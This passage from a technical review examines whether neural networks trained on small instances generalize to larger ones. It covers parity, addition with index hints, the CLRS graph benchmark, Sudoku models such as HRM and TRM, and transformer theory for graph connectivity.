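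The parity task is to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The natural method updates a running answer at each bit, so a long string takes more sequential steps than a transformer has layers. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained networks to write down the running answer. For the string 00110, with its bits labelled a to e, the network writes "+ c − d +", where + means even and − means odd. Each new token then requires only one step. All the networks trained on strings of up to 40 bits were perfect on 50-bit strings.

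Without written steps, transformers can fail even at the length they were trained on. In one experiment by Altabaa and colleagues, transformers trained on 65,536 examples of 8-bit parity got only 50% to 59% of those examples right, although a lookup table of the 256 possible strings would have been enough. Theory suggests that transformers can represent a solution, so the researchers suspect that training failed to find one. A poor score on longer strings would not measure extrapolation in this case, because the networks had not learned parity at the training length.

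The recurrent networks described earlier did much better on prefix sums, whose last bit is the parity of the whole string. They could run for more steps on longer strings, but they also received the correct answer for every prefix during training, which helps much more than a single final bit. So we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from the design of the network.

### Theorems about every length

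Huang and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner. For each length $n$, this learner chooses a transformer that is correct on every input up to length $n/2$ and is almost as simple as possible by a certain measure. If one fixed transformer-like object, with limits on how it uses position, can express the task at all lengths, then there is some length $N_0$ such that, for every $n$ above it, the chosen transformer is correct on every input up to length $n$.

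The theorem does not give a value for $N_0$. Real training also uses only a sample of the possible inputs and does not search for the simplest transformer that fits them. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes similar assumptions behind later guarantees of this kind.

To decide which tasks meet the condition, researchers often use C-RASP, a more formal relative of RASP-L. Information can move between positions in only one way, by counting:

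$$C(i) = \#\,[\,j \le i : B(j)\,].$$

A count is the number of positions up to $i$ where some condition $B$ holds. A program can check whether a string contains more 1s than 0s by comparing two counts. It can't compute parity, because it can't test whether a count is odd.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, studied how long training inputs must be for a good fit to guarantee correct answers on all longer inputs. They proved that no computable bound on this length exists for C-RASP in general, even with only two layers. Transformers with fixed numerical precision do have a computable bound, but it grows exponentially.

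Two later papers look for more useful guarantees. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) obtains a polynomial bound by measuring strings in a compressed form. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) gives bounds that cover both the number and the length of training examples, but the constants are so large that it is unclear whether the bounds can yield realistic numbers. In practice, a researcher who finds that a network works up to length 256 still has to guess whether it will work at 1,000.

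Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of C-RASP and six other theories with their own results on longer inputs. C-RASP correctly predicted 13 of 16 outcomes, more than any other theory. But transformers failed on 10 of the 16 tasks, so always predicting failure would have been correct 10 times. Of the six theories that covered all the tasks, only C-RASP was correct more often.

It was wrong about three tasks. It predicted success on two tasks with limited bracket nesting, where no network generalized. It predicted failure on the task of finding what had followed the previous occurrence of a symbol, but 5 of 27 combinations of encoding and size succeeded. Attention is good at lookups that depend on the current symbol, but counting cannot easily imitate them. The results on addition also reflect training on only 8,192 examples, compared with 30 million for the networks that reached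 100 digits.

### Help built into the input

Unfamiliar positions can make a network fail even if its procedure is sound. Index hints and similar aids raise the opposite problem, because a well-designed input can help the network succeed by completing part of the task for it.

*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* divides addition into finding the right digits and adding them with the carry. It argues that finding the digits is the main obstacle to longer sums, because adding them involves only a limited number of cases. Networks trained on 10 digits without hints often added digits next to the correct ones when tested on 11, which supports this view. Index hints reduce finding the digits to matching labels. If a network adds 100-digit numbers with hints, this is good evidence that it can match labels and pass a carry along, but not that it can line up two numbers,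 because the designers did that when they wrote the labels.

The labels also limit the size of the test. The networks that reached 100 digits used a fixed set of 102 labels, and each training sum used a random run of consecutive labels from that set. The networks were therefore trained on every label, even though no training number had more than 40 digits. This prepared them for the length of the test, but numbers of more than 102 digits would have required new labels.

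*Position Coupling* (2024) builds similar help into the encoding. It gives related tokens the same position number, so in a sum, all the digits of one column share a number. The network can then use matching positions to find the digits it needs, instead of looking for them at a distance that grows with the length of the numbers. But whoever assigns the positions must already know which tokens are related. This is easy for addition, but in a maze or a planning problem, working out which parts of the input are related can be most of the task.

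The written steps for parity give the network even more help. Zhou and colleagues chose to have the networks write down the running answer and trained them to produce it. Success at 50 bits shows that a transformer can keep following a procedure for longer than it did in training, but the network did not have to discover that procedure from strings and answers alone.

People get the same kind of help. Children learn to write sums in columns, and few adults could add two 100-digit numbers written on one line without losing their place, but we wouldn't conclude that they can't add. The networks' need for help therefore doesn't seem to count against their ability to carry, but it does mean that the result depends on the notation as well as the network.

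A model can also generate its own intermediate steps. When Altabaa and colleagues let GPT-5, a model from 2025, reason before answering, it solved most of their tasks at sizes up to 128, including parity. Without reasoning, it failed on parity. Their prompts explained the task and gave three solved examples, but no intermediate steps. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's training data, so we can't tell whether 128 bits was longer than the parity problems it was trained on.

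## Graph benchmarks and Sudoku grids where the input reveals or changes with size

Size leakage makes a test too easy to pass, because the network can use information about an instance's size or required number of steps instead of solving the task. The same parts of the input can also make the network too likely to fail if they take unfamiliar values on larger instances, as positions can for transformers. Both problems occur in the CLRS benchmark, a standard test of whether networks can learn classical algorithms.

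### The CLRS benchmark

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) covers 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, including ones for sorting, string matching and shortest paths. It represents every instance as a graph. For sorting, each node holds one number from the list, and the network outputs a pointer from each node to the one before it in sorted order. For each algorithm, a network trains on 1,000 instances with 16 nodes and is usually tested on 32 instances with 64 nodes.

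The training data also contain hints, which are the intermediate states of the algorithm. For insertion sort on the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, the hints record the list after each insertion:

```
5 2 4 3 1
2 5 4 3 1
2 4 5 3 1
2 3 4 5 1
1 2 3 4 5
```

The network learns to predict each state from the one before, and at test time it continues from its own predictions. All correct sorting algorithms give the same output, so only the hints distinguish insertion sort from quicksort.

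One graph network scored above 90% on nearly all tasks at 16 nodes but averaged 45% at 64. The best of the five designs averaged 51%. Each correct output counts toward the score, so an answer with a few wrong nodes still gets most of the points.

### The number of steps

In the original setup, the number of hints determines how many steps the network runs at test time. In effect, the experimenters run the true algorithm first and count its steps to decide when the network should stop.

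Telling a network how many steps to run can make the test too easy. A network that reaches the right answer and then loses it, as the early maze networks did, will look correct if it is stopped at the right moment. The step count can also reveal information about the instance. For example, breadth-first search explores a graph outwards from a start node, one layer at a time, so the number of steps roughly indicates how far away the farthest node is.

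Georgiev, Buffelli and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoning*, measured how well networks perform without this information. They trained networks without hints on ten of the algorithms, using inputs of up to 16 nodes, and tested them on inputs of 64. One network received the true step count at test time, and another had to learn when to stop. A third, an equilibrium network like one of the two tested on mazes with loops, received no step count in training or testing.

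| Algorithm | True step count | Learned stopping | Equilibrium network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 95% | 84% | 59% |
| Minimum spanning tree (Prim) | 94% | 88% | 89% |
| Depth-first search | 17% | 29% | 41% |
| Insertion sort | 27% | 34% | 87% |
| Average of all ten | 71.4% | 70.1% | 75.4% |

Withholding the count lowered the average by about one point, so this leak explains little of the overall score. But the average combines losses of 6 to 10 points on some tasks with gains on others, and with only three seeds per task, some of these differences may be noise. The equilibrium network differs in more than the missing count, so its higher average doesn't measure leakage. Its poor result on binary search seems to come from how the benchmark presents the task, since Georgiev and colleagues found that the network did much better with a redesigned input.

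### Node indices

Each node in the benchmark carries a number that marks its place in the order, which some algorithms need to break ties. Depth-first search, for example, always takes the unexplored neighbour with the lowest index. Node $i$ of $n$ receives the number $(i-1)/n$, so the numbers of consecutive nodes differ by 1/16 in the training graphs and by 1/64 in the test graphs.

The last index, $(n-1)/n$, reveals the size of the graph, but this encoding mainly makes failure too likely. Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, demonstrated this without changing the size. They took a network that was perfect at depth-first search on 16-node graphs and gave it the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph, with the edges between them. The network failed only because the indices now ran from 0 to about 0.25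 instead of 0 to about 1, even though the input was still a 16-node graph of the familiar kind.

Mahdavi and colleagues then replaced the indices in about half of the training graphs with random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted in increasing order, much like randomizing positional encodings in transformers. At 64 nodes, accuracy rose from 27% to 48% on finding the subarray with the largest sum and from 81% to 92% on choosing the best order for multiplying matrices. Depth-first search improved only from 25% to 32%, and string matching did not improve. Average accuracy across all 24 distinct tasks rose from 69.2% to 71.1%.

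Unfamiliar indices explain some failures, but most of the failure on depth-first search has another cause. Training on 100,000 small graphs instead of 1,000 had a larger effect, raising the average from 60.9% to 69.2%. Some of the benchmark's low early scores therefore came from too few small training examples, not from an inability to handle large graphs.

### The length of the answer

A graph network gives one output per node, so its answer always has the right length, which makes the test slightly easier to pass. A language model has to write its answer token by token and then produce an end marker. Training on short answers rewards any way of predicting when that marker comes, including counting up to the lengths that occurred in training. A model that learns to count this way is more likely to fail on longer answers, even if it can work out every element correctly.

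Bounsi, Markeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers meet Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, trained transformers on a text version of CLRS. The training problems had sizes 4 to 8 and 12, and the test added sizes 10 and 14. At the new sizes, a common failure on both simple and complex algorithms was an answer of the wrong length, such as a sorted list with too many numbers. Any such answer scored zero, even if the only mistake was one extra number.

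Size 10 lies between two training sizes, so the problem is not limited to longer inputs. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the end marker, because a transformer can also lose track of its position in the output. But the transformers got the length right much more often when they could read the internal state of a graph network trained on the same tasks, which suggests that tracking size was a large part of their difficulty.

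### The edge of a picture

A convolutional network can get information about a picture's size from its edges. A 3 × 3 filter centred on an edge pixel extends outside the picture, and designers usually fill the missing places with zeros. If every pixel is 1 and the filter adds the nine values it covers, the result is 9 in the interior, 6 along an edge and 4 in a corner. A second layer gives 81 deep inside the picture but 72 one pixel in from an edge. Each further layer carries the difference one pixel further inwards, so a deep network can compute every pixel's distance from the edges.

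Zero padding can distort the test by making it easier or harder. In a sum written as a string, it marks both ends of the input, which makes the first and last digits easier to find. But in a large maze, many cells are farther from the edge than any cell was in training, and a network that learned to rely on distance from the edge could fail.

The maze network of Bansal and colleagues could carry information about the edges across an entire 9 × 9 maze in its 30 training repetitions. Its high scores on much larger mazes suggest that it did not rely on this information in a way that hurt its performance. Schwarzschild and colleagues padded their training mazes, which kept the edges the same distance apart, but the width of the padding then indicated the size of the maze.

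### Graph statistics that change with size

The benchmark generates most of its graphs by connecting each pair of nodes with a fixed probability, usually 0.5, so a node has 7.5 neighbours on average in a 16-node graph and 31.5 in a 64-node graph. Larger graphs generated this way are also more likely to be connected. The standard test therefore changes structure as well as size.

Mahdavi and colleagues separated these changes by using graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours. The table gives the percentage of graphs on which a network got every node right.

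| Task | 16 → 32 nodes | 4 → 8 neighbours, size fixed | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Depth-first search | 4% | 82% | 0.1% |
| Minimum spanning tree (Prim) | 53% | 4% | 7% |
| Average of nine tasks | 51% | 58% | 45% |

Networks failed at depth-first search mainly because of graph size, and at Prim's algorithm mainly because of the number of neighbours. On Prim's algorithm, they did considerably better on larger graphs when the number of neighbours was familiar. The change in the number of neighbours therefore made failure more likely than the change in size alone would have, and someone who saw only a combined score might wrongly conclude that a network could not extend the algorithm to larger graphs.

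The scores also depend heavily on whether accuracy is measured per node or per graph. On the larger graphs with four neighbours per node, the network got 82% of the nodes right in depth-first search, but got every node right in only 4% of the graphs. For Prim's algorithm, the figures were 95% and 53%.

Graph statistics can also make a test too easy to pass. In an $n$-node random graph with an edge probability of 0.5, two unconnected nodes have no common neighbour with probability $0.75^{n-2}$. A 16-node graph contains about one such pair on average. At 64 nodes, only about one graph in 55,000 contains any, so in almost all graphs every node is within two steps of every other. Breadth-first search therefore needs no more layers on these larger graphs than on the small ones, and often fewer. A high score shows that the network can handle more nodes and neighbours, but it is almost no evidence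 that the network can handle longer chains of dependent steps.

The task of finding bridges has a similar weakness. A bridge is an edge whose removal splits a connected part of a graph in two. A network trained by Mahdavi and colleagues scored 98% on the benchmark's larger graphs, but nearly all the bridges there lay on chains that branched off a well-connected part. The researchers therefore built pairs of graphs, with two dense communities in each graph. In one graph of each pair, a single edge joined the communities, so it was a bridge. In the other, a second edge also joined them, so the first was not a bridge. The network classified the first edge correctly in both graphs for only 7 of 1,000 pairs, while random guessing would have succeeded on about 250.

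This is strong evidence that the network had learned a heuristic for the bridges that random graphs usually contain. Tests on still larger random graphs might never have revealed this. *SALSA-CLRS* (2023) therefore extends the benchmark with sparse graphs of several types, up to 100 times the training size. It covers four of the original problems and two from distributed and randomized computing, and its results reveal limitations that may not show up in the original test. The variety of graph types is at least as important as the increase in size, because one statistical regularity is then less likely to hold throughout the test.

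### What networks do with hints

In the comparison by Mahdavi and colleagues, hints usually made networks generalize worse to larger instances, even though they give a network far more information about the intended procedure than answers alone. One graph network averaged 51% at 64 nodes with hints and 60% without them, and it did better without hints on 22 of the 30 tasks. Two other designs also had higher averages without hints.

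A network can also make little use of its hints. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* examines the benchmark's standard network on lists of 16 numbers. During training, the error on the final answer fell quickly while the error on the hints hardly changed. The researchers fed the network's internal state after each step into the part that produces the final answer. After four steps, this gave a fully sorted list in half of 64 cases, although insertion sort never finished before step 14. The network was evidently not following insertion sort, even though its training data described every step.

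The same researchers built a second network that did follow insertion sort. After training on lists of 16 numbers, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers correctly. But they had given it the result of every comparison, a fixed set of states for each node and a chain that allowed only neighbouring numbers to change places. They also trained one component to recognize when each insertion was complete. Without this training, the network sorted no lists, even at length 16. The result shows that a network can carry out insertion sort reliably on longer lists than it was trained on, but the researchers had supplied much of the algorithm.

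### Recent scores

Scores on CLRS are now close to the maximum. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) reported an average of 96.6%. Its network keeps a state for every pair of nodes and updates the pair $(i,k)$ by combining $(i,j)$ and $(j,k)$ for every intermediate node $j$. It receives no hints at test time. When Yu, Zeng and Ye extended the test to 256 nodes, networks trained without hints generally did better than those trained with them.

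*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, November 2026) reports 97.2% with a single network for all 30 tasks, trained without hints. Choosing settings separately for each task raised this to 98.0%, although Mohsenvand made some of those choices after seeing results. FloydNet's average includes ten scores from networks trained with hints. Without those, it is about two points lower than Mohsenvand's result from training a separate network for each task.

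An average accuracy of 97% can leave many instances wrong. If each of 64 outputs were independently correct 97% of the time, only 14% of answers would be entirely correct. Some recent results are much stronger. In one setting, Mohsenvand's network solved depth-first search exactly on every test graph of 64, 96 and 128 nodes, where earlier networks had done very badly. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) reports that an earlier model, which keeps discrete states separate from numerical values, solved several CLRS problems completely. According to Mohsenvand, however, that model learned from the true intermediate states and ran for the true number of steps. Without hints, it labelled only 79% of nodes correctly in breadth-first search on 64-node graphs.

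Two of Mohsenvand's other results help to explain earlier failures. The network scored 90.0% on finding strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another along directed edges. Small training graphs rarely contained some important cases. Mohsenvand changed small graphs one edge at a time and added those on which several saved networks disagreed to the training data. The score rose to 97.1%. Much of the apparent difficulty with larger graphs therefore came from gaps in the small ones.

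Another experiment tested whether networks could find the highest-priority item in a set. A network trained on sets of at most 16 items scored only 42% on sets of 4,096, because it spread its attention over too many candidates. When Mohsenvand kept the same weights but made the network count only the best-scoring candidates, it was right at least 99.96% of the time at every size. The network had learned the right comparisons, but its method of combining them failed on large sets.

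### Sudoku and symbols that never occurred in training

A larger Sudoku grid also uses more symbols. Each row, column and box of a 9 × 9 grid must contain the digits 1 to 9. A 16 × 16 grid needs 16 symbols, including seven that a network trained on 9 × 9 grids has never received.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), both from 2025, are well-known networks for such puzzles. Both repeatedly update an internal state and produce the whole solution from it. HRM has two interacting parts that update at different rates, while TRM is smaller and simpler. During training, each network learns a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, for every symbol. When trained on 9 × 9 puzzles, they have no embedding or output for the symbol 10, so they can't run on a 16 × 16 puzzle without being changed or retrained.

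We can't infer anything about their procedure from this, because a network could have learned to solve Sudoku perfectly, by search or any other method, and still have no way to receive the symbol 10.

Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, removed this obstacle. Their network has a separate slot for every combination of cell and symbol. If a cell contains a 3, the network puts a learned vector $d$ in that cell's third slot and zeros in the others:

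```
4 × 4 grid    0  0  d  0
9 × 9 grid    0  0  d  0  0  0  0  0  0
```

Every digit uses the same vector $d$, so adding a symbol only requires another slot. The network alternates between passing information among cells and among symbols. It is symbol-equivariant, so exchanging two digits throughout a puzzle exchanges them in the answer and changes nothing else.

Freinschlag and colleagues trained all three networks only on 9 × 9 puzzles. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved completely, followed by the percentage of blank cells filled in correctly.

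| Grid | HRM | TRM | Symbol-equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0% / 29% | 0% / 46% | 95% / 99% |
| 9 × 9 | 64% / 86% | 72% / 90% | 94% / 98% |
| 16 × 16 | cannot run | cannot run | 0% / 52% |
| 25 × 25 | cannot run | cannot run | 0% / 31% |

The symbol-equivariant network solved none of the 216 puzzles at 16 × 16 or the 42 at 25 × 25. But it filled in far more cells correctly than random guessing, which would get about 6% and 4% right. So some of what it learned carries over to larger grids, but not enough to solve them reliably.

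The network ran for only 16 steps at every size, which may also have been too few. At 9 × 9, increasing this to 128 raised its score from 94% to 99%, and larger puzzles can need longer chains of deductions. Its scores of zero at 16 × 16 and 25 × 25 may therefore understate what it could do with more steps.

HRM and TRM can run on 4 × 4 puzzles, because their vocabulary includes the symbols 1 to 4, but they solved none. Freinschlag and colleagues concluded that these networks had not learned the intrinsic rules of Sudoku. They may be right, but the test changes the layout as well as the number of symbols. The boxes shrink from 3 × 3 to 2 × 2, and training on one grid size does not determine how the boxes should change with the grid. If a network reads the cells row by row, the cell directly below another also comes four places later instead of nine. The symbol-equivariant network succeeded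 at 4 × 4, but it had a two-dimensional positional encoding that may have helped it with the new layout, so the comparison does not show how much of its success came from its treatment of symbols.

### Reasoning or guessing at the training size

Keeping the grid at 9 × 9 avoids all these complications. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, kept this size and tested HRM, which had trained on extremely hard puzzles, on very easy ones made by blanking a single row or even a single cell of a completed grid. HRM often found the answer and then changed it, and it kept a correct answer on only about 75% of these puzzles. In rarer cases it never found the answer, even with one blank cell. It could also overwrite digits given in the puzzle.

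These puzzles were easy but unlike those in training, as was 2 × 2, which the Neural GPU got wrong. Ren and Liu added copies of the training puzzles with some of the blanks filled in to the training set. This removed the failures on easy puzzles and raised the score on hard ones from 55.0% to 59.9%.

On a hard puzzle, HRM usually did not improve its answer gradually. The error stayed almost constant for many steps and then suddenly fell to zero, or never fell at all. Some runs settled on a wrong grid. To investigate these cases, Ren and Liu counted the repeated digits in an answer $\hat{y}$:

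$$\mathcal{E}(\hat{y}) = \sum_{u}\sum_{d=1}^{9} \max\big(0,\ \text{count}(d,u)-1\big).$$

Here $u$ runs over the rows, columns and boxes, and $\text{count}(d,u)$ is the number of times digit $d$ appears in $u$. In one example, moving HRM's state from a wrong resting point towards the correct one first increased the number of conflicts slightly and then reduced it to zero. This could explain why the network got stuck. But Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimizes this quantity, so their result does not show that HRM is a mesa-optimizer.

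They concluded that HRM seems to guess rather than reason, and they improved it by allowing more guesses. Solving each puzzle in nine additional versions with the digits relabelled, and taking a majority vote, raised the score from 55.0% to 73.2%. Voting among ten networks saved at different points in training, without the relabelled puzzles, raised it from 55.0% to 64.2%. Both methods together, along with the simplified training puzzles, gave 96.9%. The combined system is close to search because it produces several candidate answers and chooses among them, but the experimenters added that procedure.

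Relabelling the digits improved HRM's results, which is perhaps the best evidence about its procedure. Swapping the 3s and 7s in a Sudoku does not change its logic, so if HRM applied the rules in the same way to every digit, it would solve both versions or neither. Relabelling changed which puzzles HRM solved, so its procedure must depend partly on which digits appear where.

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) instead describe HRM as gradually refining a solution while taking the constraints into account. The average number of wrong cells across 500 puzzles fell steadily during the model's 16 steps. Freezing one of its two internal states early in the run lowered cell accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and freezing it later lowered accuracy less.

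These results conflict less than the descriptions suggest. If puzzles improve suddenly but at different steps, the average still falls smoothly, and Ren and Liu also saw a smooth average. Freezing the state later would also do less harm if more puzzles were already solved by then. Distinguishing gradual refinement from well-informed guessing therefore requires following individual puzzles, where Ren and Liu's evidence for sudden jumps is stronger.

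## Graph connectivity and a rule about node degrees

Tests on random graphs can fail to reveal a heuristic in an even simpler task, connectivity, which is to decide which pairs of nodes have a path between them. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes until they were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. The same networks got almost no graphs right when the 20 nodes formed two separate chains or two separate cliques (groups in which every node is directly linked to every other). In their theory, whether training produces an algorithm or a heuristic depends on how far apart the nodes in the training graphs are.

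### Two chains and two cliques

The network receives each graph as an adjacency matrix $A$, a table with a 1 wherever two nodes are neighbours. Ye and colleagues also put a 1 on the diagonal, as if every node neighboured itself. Here is a graph with five nodes, its matrix and the matrix multiplied by itself:

```
a---b---c     d---e

        A                   A × A
    a b c d e             a b c d e
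a   1 1 0 0 0         a   2 2 1 0 0
b   1 1 1 0 0         b   2 3 2 0 0
c   0 1 1 0 0         c   1 2 2 0 0
d   0 0 0 1 1         d   0 0 0 2 2
e   0 0 0 1 1         e   0 0 0 2 2
```

Each entry of $A^2$ counts the ways to get from one node to another in two steps, where a step may stay in place. The entry for a and c is 1 because the only two-step route goes through b. An entry of $A^k$ is positive exactly when the two nodes are at most $k$ steps apart. Nodes c and d are in different components, the separate pieces of the graph, so their entry is 0 in every power. The diameter is the largest distance between two nodes in the same component, which is 2 in this graph. Once $k$ reaches the diameter, the positive entries of $A^k$ correctly mark all the connected pairs and no others.

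Ye and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer on a billion graphs in which each pair of nodes was joined with probability 0.08. They counted the network's answer for a graph as correct only if it classified every pair of nodes correctly.

The network's input layer accepts exactly 20 nodes, so nobody could test it on larger graphs. The tests on chains and cliques change the graphs' structure but not their size, and they aren't especially difficult. In two chains of ten nodes each, the longest distance between connected nodes is 9, which a two-layer network can in principle handle. In two cliques, the adjacency matrix is already the correct answer, so a network that returned its input unchanged would be right.

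These graphs are hard for a network that relies on degrees. A node's degree is its number of neighbours, and in a graph made of two separate cliques of ten nodes, every node has degree 9. Any rule that uses only degrees must therefore give the same answer for all 190 pairs of nodes. Of these pairs, 90 are connected and 100 are not, so the rule can get at most 53% of them right.

But the network can't have been using only degrees. A random graph of the training kind contains, on average, about 0.76 separate pairs (two nodes joined only to each other), and roughly half of the graphs contain at least one. The network got nearly all of these random graphs exactly right, so it must have used some information about which nodes are joined to which. Its failure on chains and cliques is therefore better evidence that it combined this information with degrees than that it used degrees alone.

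### How far a network can reach with L layers

To explain the failure, Ye and colleagues studied a simplified network called the Disentangled Transformer. It starts with the list $h_0 = [I, A]$ for all the nodes, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each layer then appends the result of

$$\text{Attn}(h; W) = \frac{1}{n}\,\text{ReLU}(h W h^\top)\, h$$

to what the network already has. $W$ contains the learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the sum of all the blocks in the final list, and a positive entry means "connected".

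Suppose that $W$ is the identity and that $h$ contains the power $A^m$. Then $h h^\top$ contains $A^{2m}$, which links each node to every node up to $2m$ steps away, because their neighbourhoods of radius $m$ overlap. Multiplying by $h$ again gives $A^{3m}$. This copies to each node the information stored at the nodes it is linked to, which reaches another $m$ steps. Each layer therefore triples the distance, from 1 step at the start to 3, 9 and 27.

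This construction proves that an $L$-layer network can be perfect on every graph with a diameter of at most $3^L$. Ye and colleagues also proved that the limit is exact if the weights are never negative. With enough nodes (23 are sufficient for two layers), any such network fails on some graph of diameter $3^L + 1$. The proof considers two cases:

1. On some graph, a layer gives a positive score to two nodes in different components. One can then keep the few edges responsible for this mistake and use the remaining nodes to build a chain of length $3^L + 1$. The mistake survives to the output.
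2. No layer ever makes this mistake on any graph. Information then spreads by at most a factor of three per layer, so the network misses the two ends of a chain of length $3^L + 1$.

Trained networks showed the same limit, although their weights could be negative. Two-layer simplified networks classified more than 99% of connected pairs correctly up to distance 9, and three-layer networks did so up to distance 27, but neither was reliable at greater distances. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9. This is good evidence that the networks computed something like matrix powers, because a pure degree rule does not depend on distance.

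In an earlier paper, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a transformer with $d$ layers can solve connectivity on any graph of up to $2^{(d-20)/2}$ nodes. This result limits the number of nodes instead of the diameter. Their construction doubles the path length at each stage, and the formula gives 29 layers for 20 nodes. The two results concern different kinds of transformer, but only an exact limit such as $3^L$ lets researchers sort training graphs into those a network can solve and those it can't. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* examines directed graphs, where transformers can also merge paths.

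Computing matrix powers gives the right answer for all pairs of nodes at once without comparing candidate paths. Like dead-end filling, it therefore involves no search in the sense used here.

### The algorithmic and heuristic channels

Renumbering a graph's nodes doesn't change its connectivity, so the correct answers should move to the new numbers. Ye and colleagues proved that if every layer of the simplified network has this symmetry and no weights are negative, then each $n \times n$ block of $W$ has the form $aI + bJ$, where $J$ is a matrix of 1s. Networks trained without this restriction came close to the same form.

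A single block applied to the adjacency matrix shows what the two parts do:

$$A(aI + bJ)A = aA^2 + b\,dd^\top.$$

Here $d$ lists the degree of each node, plus 1 for the diagonal entry. The first term is the algorithmic channel, which extends paths and is always zero for nodes in different components. The second is the heuristic channel, which adds $b\,d_i d_j$ to the score of nodes $i$ and $j$ whether or not a path connects them. It adds $b$ for two isolated nodes and $100b$ for two nodes in different cliques of ten.

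On random graphs, this heuristic is often right, because most nodes with many neighbours belong to the largest component. Whether training keeps it depends on which pairs still have large errors. Let $q$ be the network's predicted probability that two nodes are connected. When a small increase in $b$ raises the scores of two pairs equally, the training loss of Ye and colleagues weighs them as follows:

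- An unconnected pair pushes $b$ down with weight 1.
- A connected pair pushes $b$ up with weight $(1-q)/q$.

Early in training, $q$ is low for most connected pairs, so they contribute strongly to the gradient and both channels grow. The algorithmic channel then learns to connect the pairs within its reach, which raises their $q$. At $q = 0.99$, a connected pair has a weight of only about 0.01 in the gradient, so the unconnected pairs outweigh the connected ones and drive $b$ towards zero.

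The algorithmic channel can't raise the scores of pairs more than $3^L$ steps apart. A pair stuck at $q = 0.01$ pushes $b$ up with weight 99, as much as 99 unconnected pairs push it down. A few such pairs can therefore keep the heuristic in the network, even if it causes mistakes elsewhere.

The theorem behind this explanation proves that a connected graph beyond capacity strengthens the heuristic, but it doesn't cover disconnected graphs. With 20 nodes and an edge probability of 0.08, fewer than 3% of random graphs are connected. A graph with several components can contain both a distant pair and unconnected pairs. These have opposing effects on the heuristic, and which effect is stronger depends on the graph. The explanation is plausible for the original experiment, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

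### Removing the graphs beyond capacity

If distant pairs promote the heuristic, removing them from the training data should weaken it. Ye and colleagues first tested this on a simplified one-layer network with a capacity of 3, using random graphs of eight nodes. When they trained it on all graphs, the heuristic channel's share of the weights grew for about 200 of the 10,000 training steps and then shrank, but the channel remained part of the solution. When they trained only on graphs with a diameter of at most 3, the algorithmic channel made up nearly all of the weights.

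This is stronger evidence of an algorithm than a test score, because the construction above proves that weights of the purely algorithmic form can solve every graph within capacity, and the researchers could check how close the trained weights came to that form. The network also tolerated a small share of graphs beyond capacity. It made no errors on two separate chains as long as the algorithmic channel accounted for more than about 90% of the weights.

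Removing too many graphs from the training data hurt performance. A one-layer network trained only on graphs with diameters up to 2 solved test chains of length 2 but failed on chains of length 3. It did not extrapolate to the longer chains even though they were within its capacity and its training data contained no graphs beyond that capacity. Allowing diameters up to 4 caused trouble on both lengths, and a limit of 3 worked best.

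The remedy also worked on standard transformers. Ye and colleagues repeated the original two-layer experiment but trained only on 20-node graphs with a diameter of at most 9. The resulting network generalized to two separate chains and did better on two cliques than the network trained on all graphs, which had failed to generalize to the chains. The longest distance in the test chains was 9, though, so the network had to handle a new arrangement of nodes but no greater distance than in training.

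Their results with deeper networks are harder to explain. A 20-node graph has a diameter of at most 19, which a chain reaches. That is within the three-layer simplified network's capacity of 27, so the theory gives no reason for distant pairs to favour the heuristic. But Ye and colleagues report that the standard transformer still failed on chains and cliques after they added layers and searched extensively over training settings. They suggest that a network also needs training graphs right at its capacity. This could explain why a deep network fails at distances it never encountered, but it is less clear why it would fail on two cliques, where every connected pair is one step apart. Either the two-channel theory leaves out something about standard transformers, or the deeper ones were harder to train for some other reason.

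### Reusing one layer to reach farther

A weight-tied network could avoid the fixed limit of $3^L$ by running for more steps at test time. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied a single attention layer repeatedly to graph connectivity. They trained it with three repetitions on eight separate chains of four nodes. With six repetitions, it was exactly right on two separate chains of sixteen nodes, but it failed with fewer or more. Both graphs have 32 nodes, so the test increases difficulty without increasing size.

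Their analysis explains why extra repetitions first help and then hurt. After $t$ repetitions, the network's state is

$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t - 1)/2}\,(P^{3^t} - E).$$

$P$ is a rescaled adjacency matrix, whose powers spread information through each component. Every entry of $E$ is $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of nodes, so $E$ treats all pairs of nodes alike. The learned number $\gamma$ determines how quickly information about the graph fades. If $\gamma$ is 0.999, for example, the factor multiplying the graph term is 0.99 after three repetitions, 0.69 after six and 0.04 after eight. The network then starts to connect nodes in different components.

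As in the work of Ye and colleagues, the problem comes from training graphs that the network cannot finish in the available steps. Yang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, training on graphs with more than one component settles on

$$\gamma_* = \left(1 + \frac{\delta}{\kappa}\right)^{-2/(3^K - 1)}.$$

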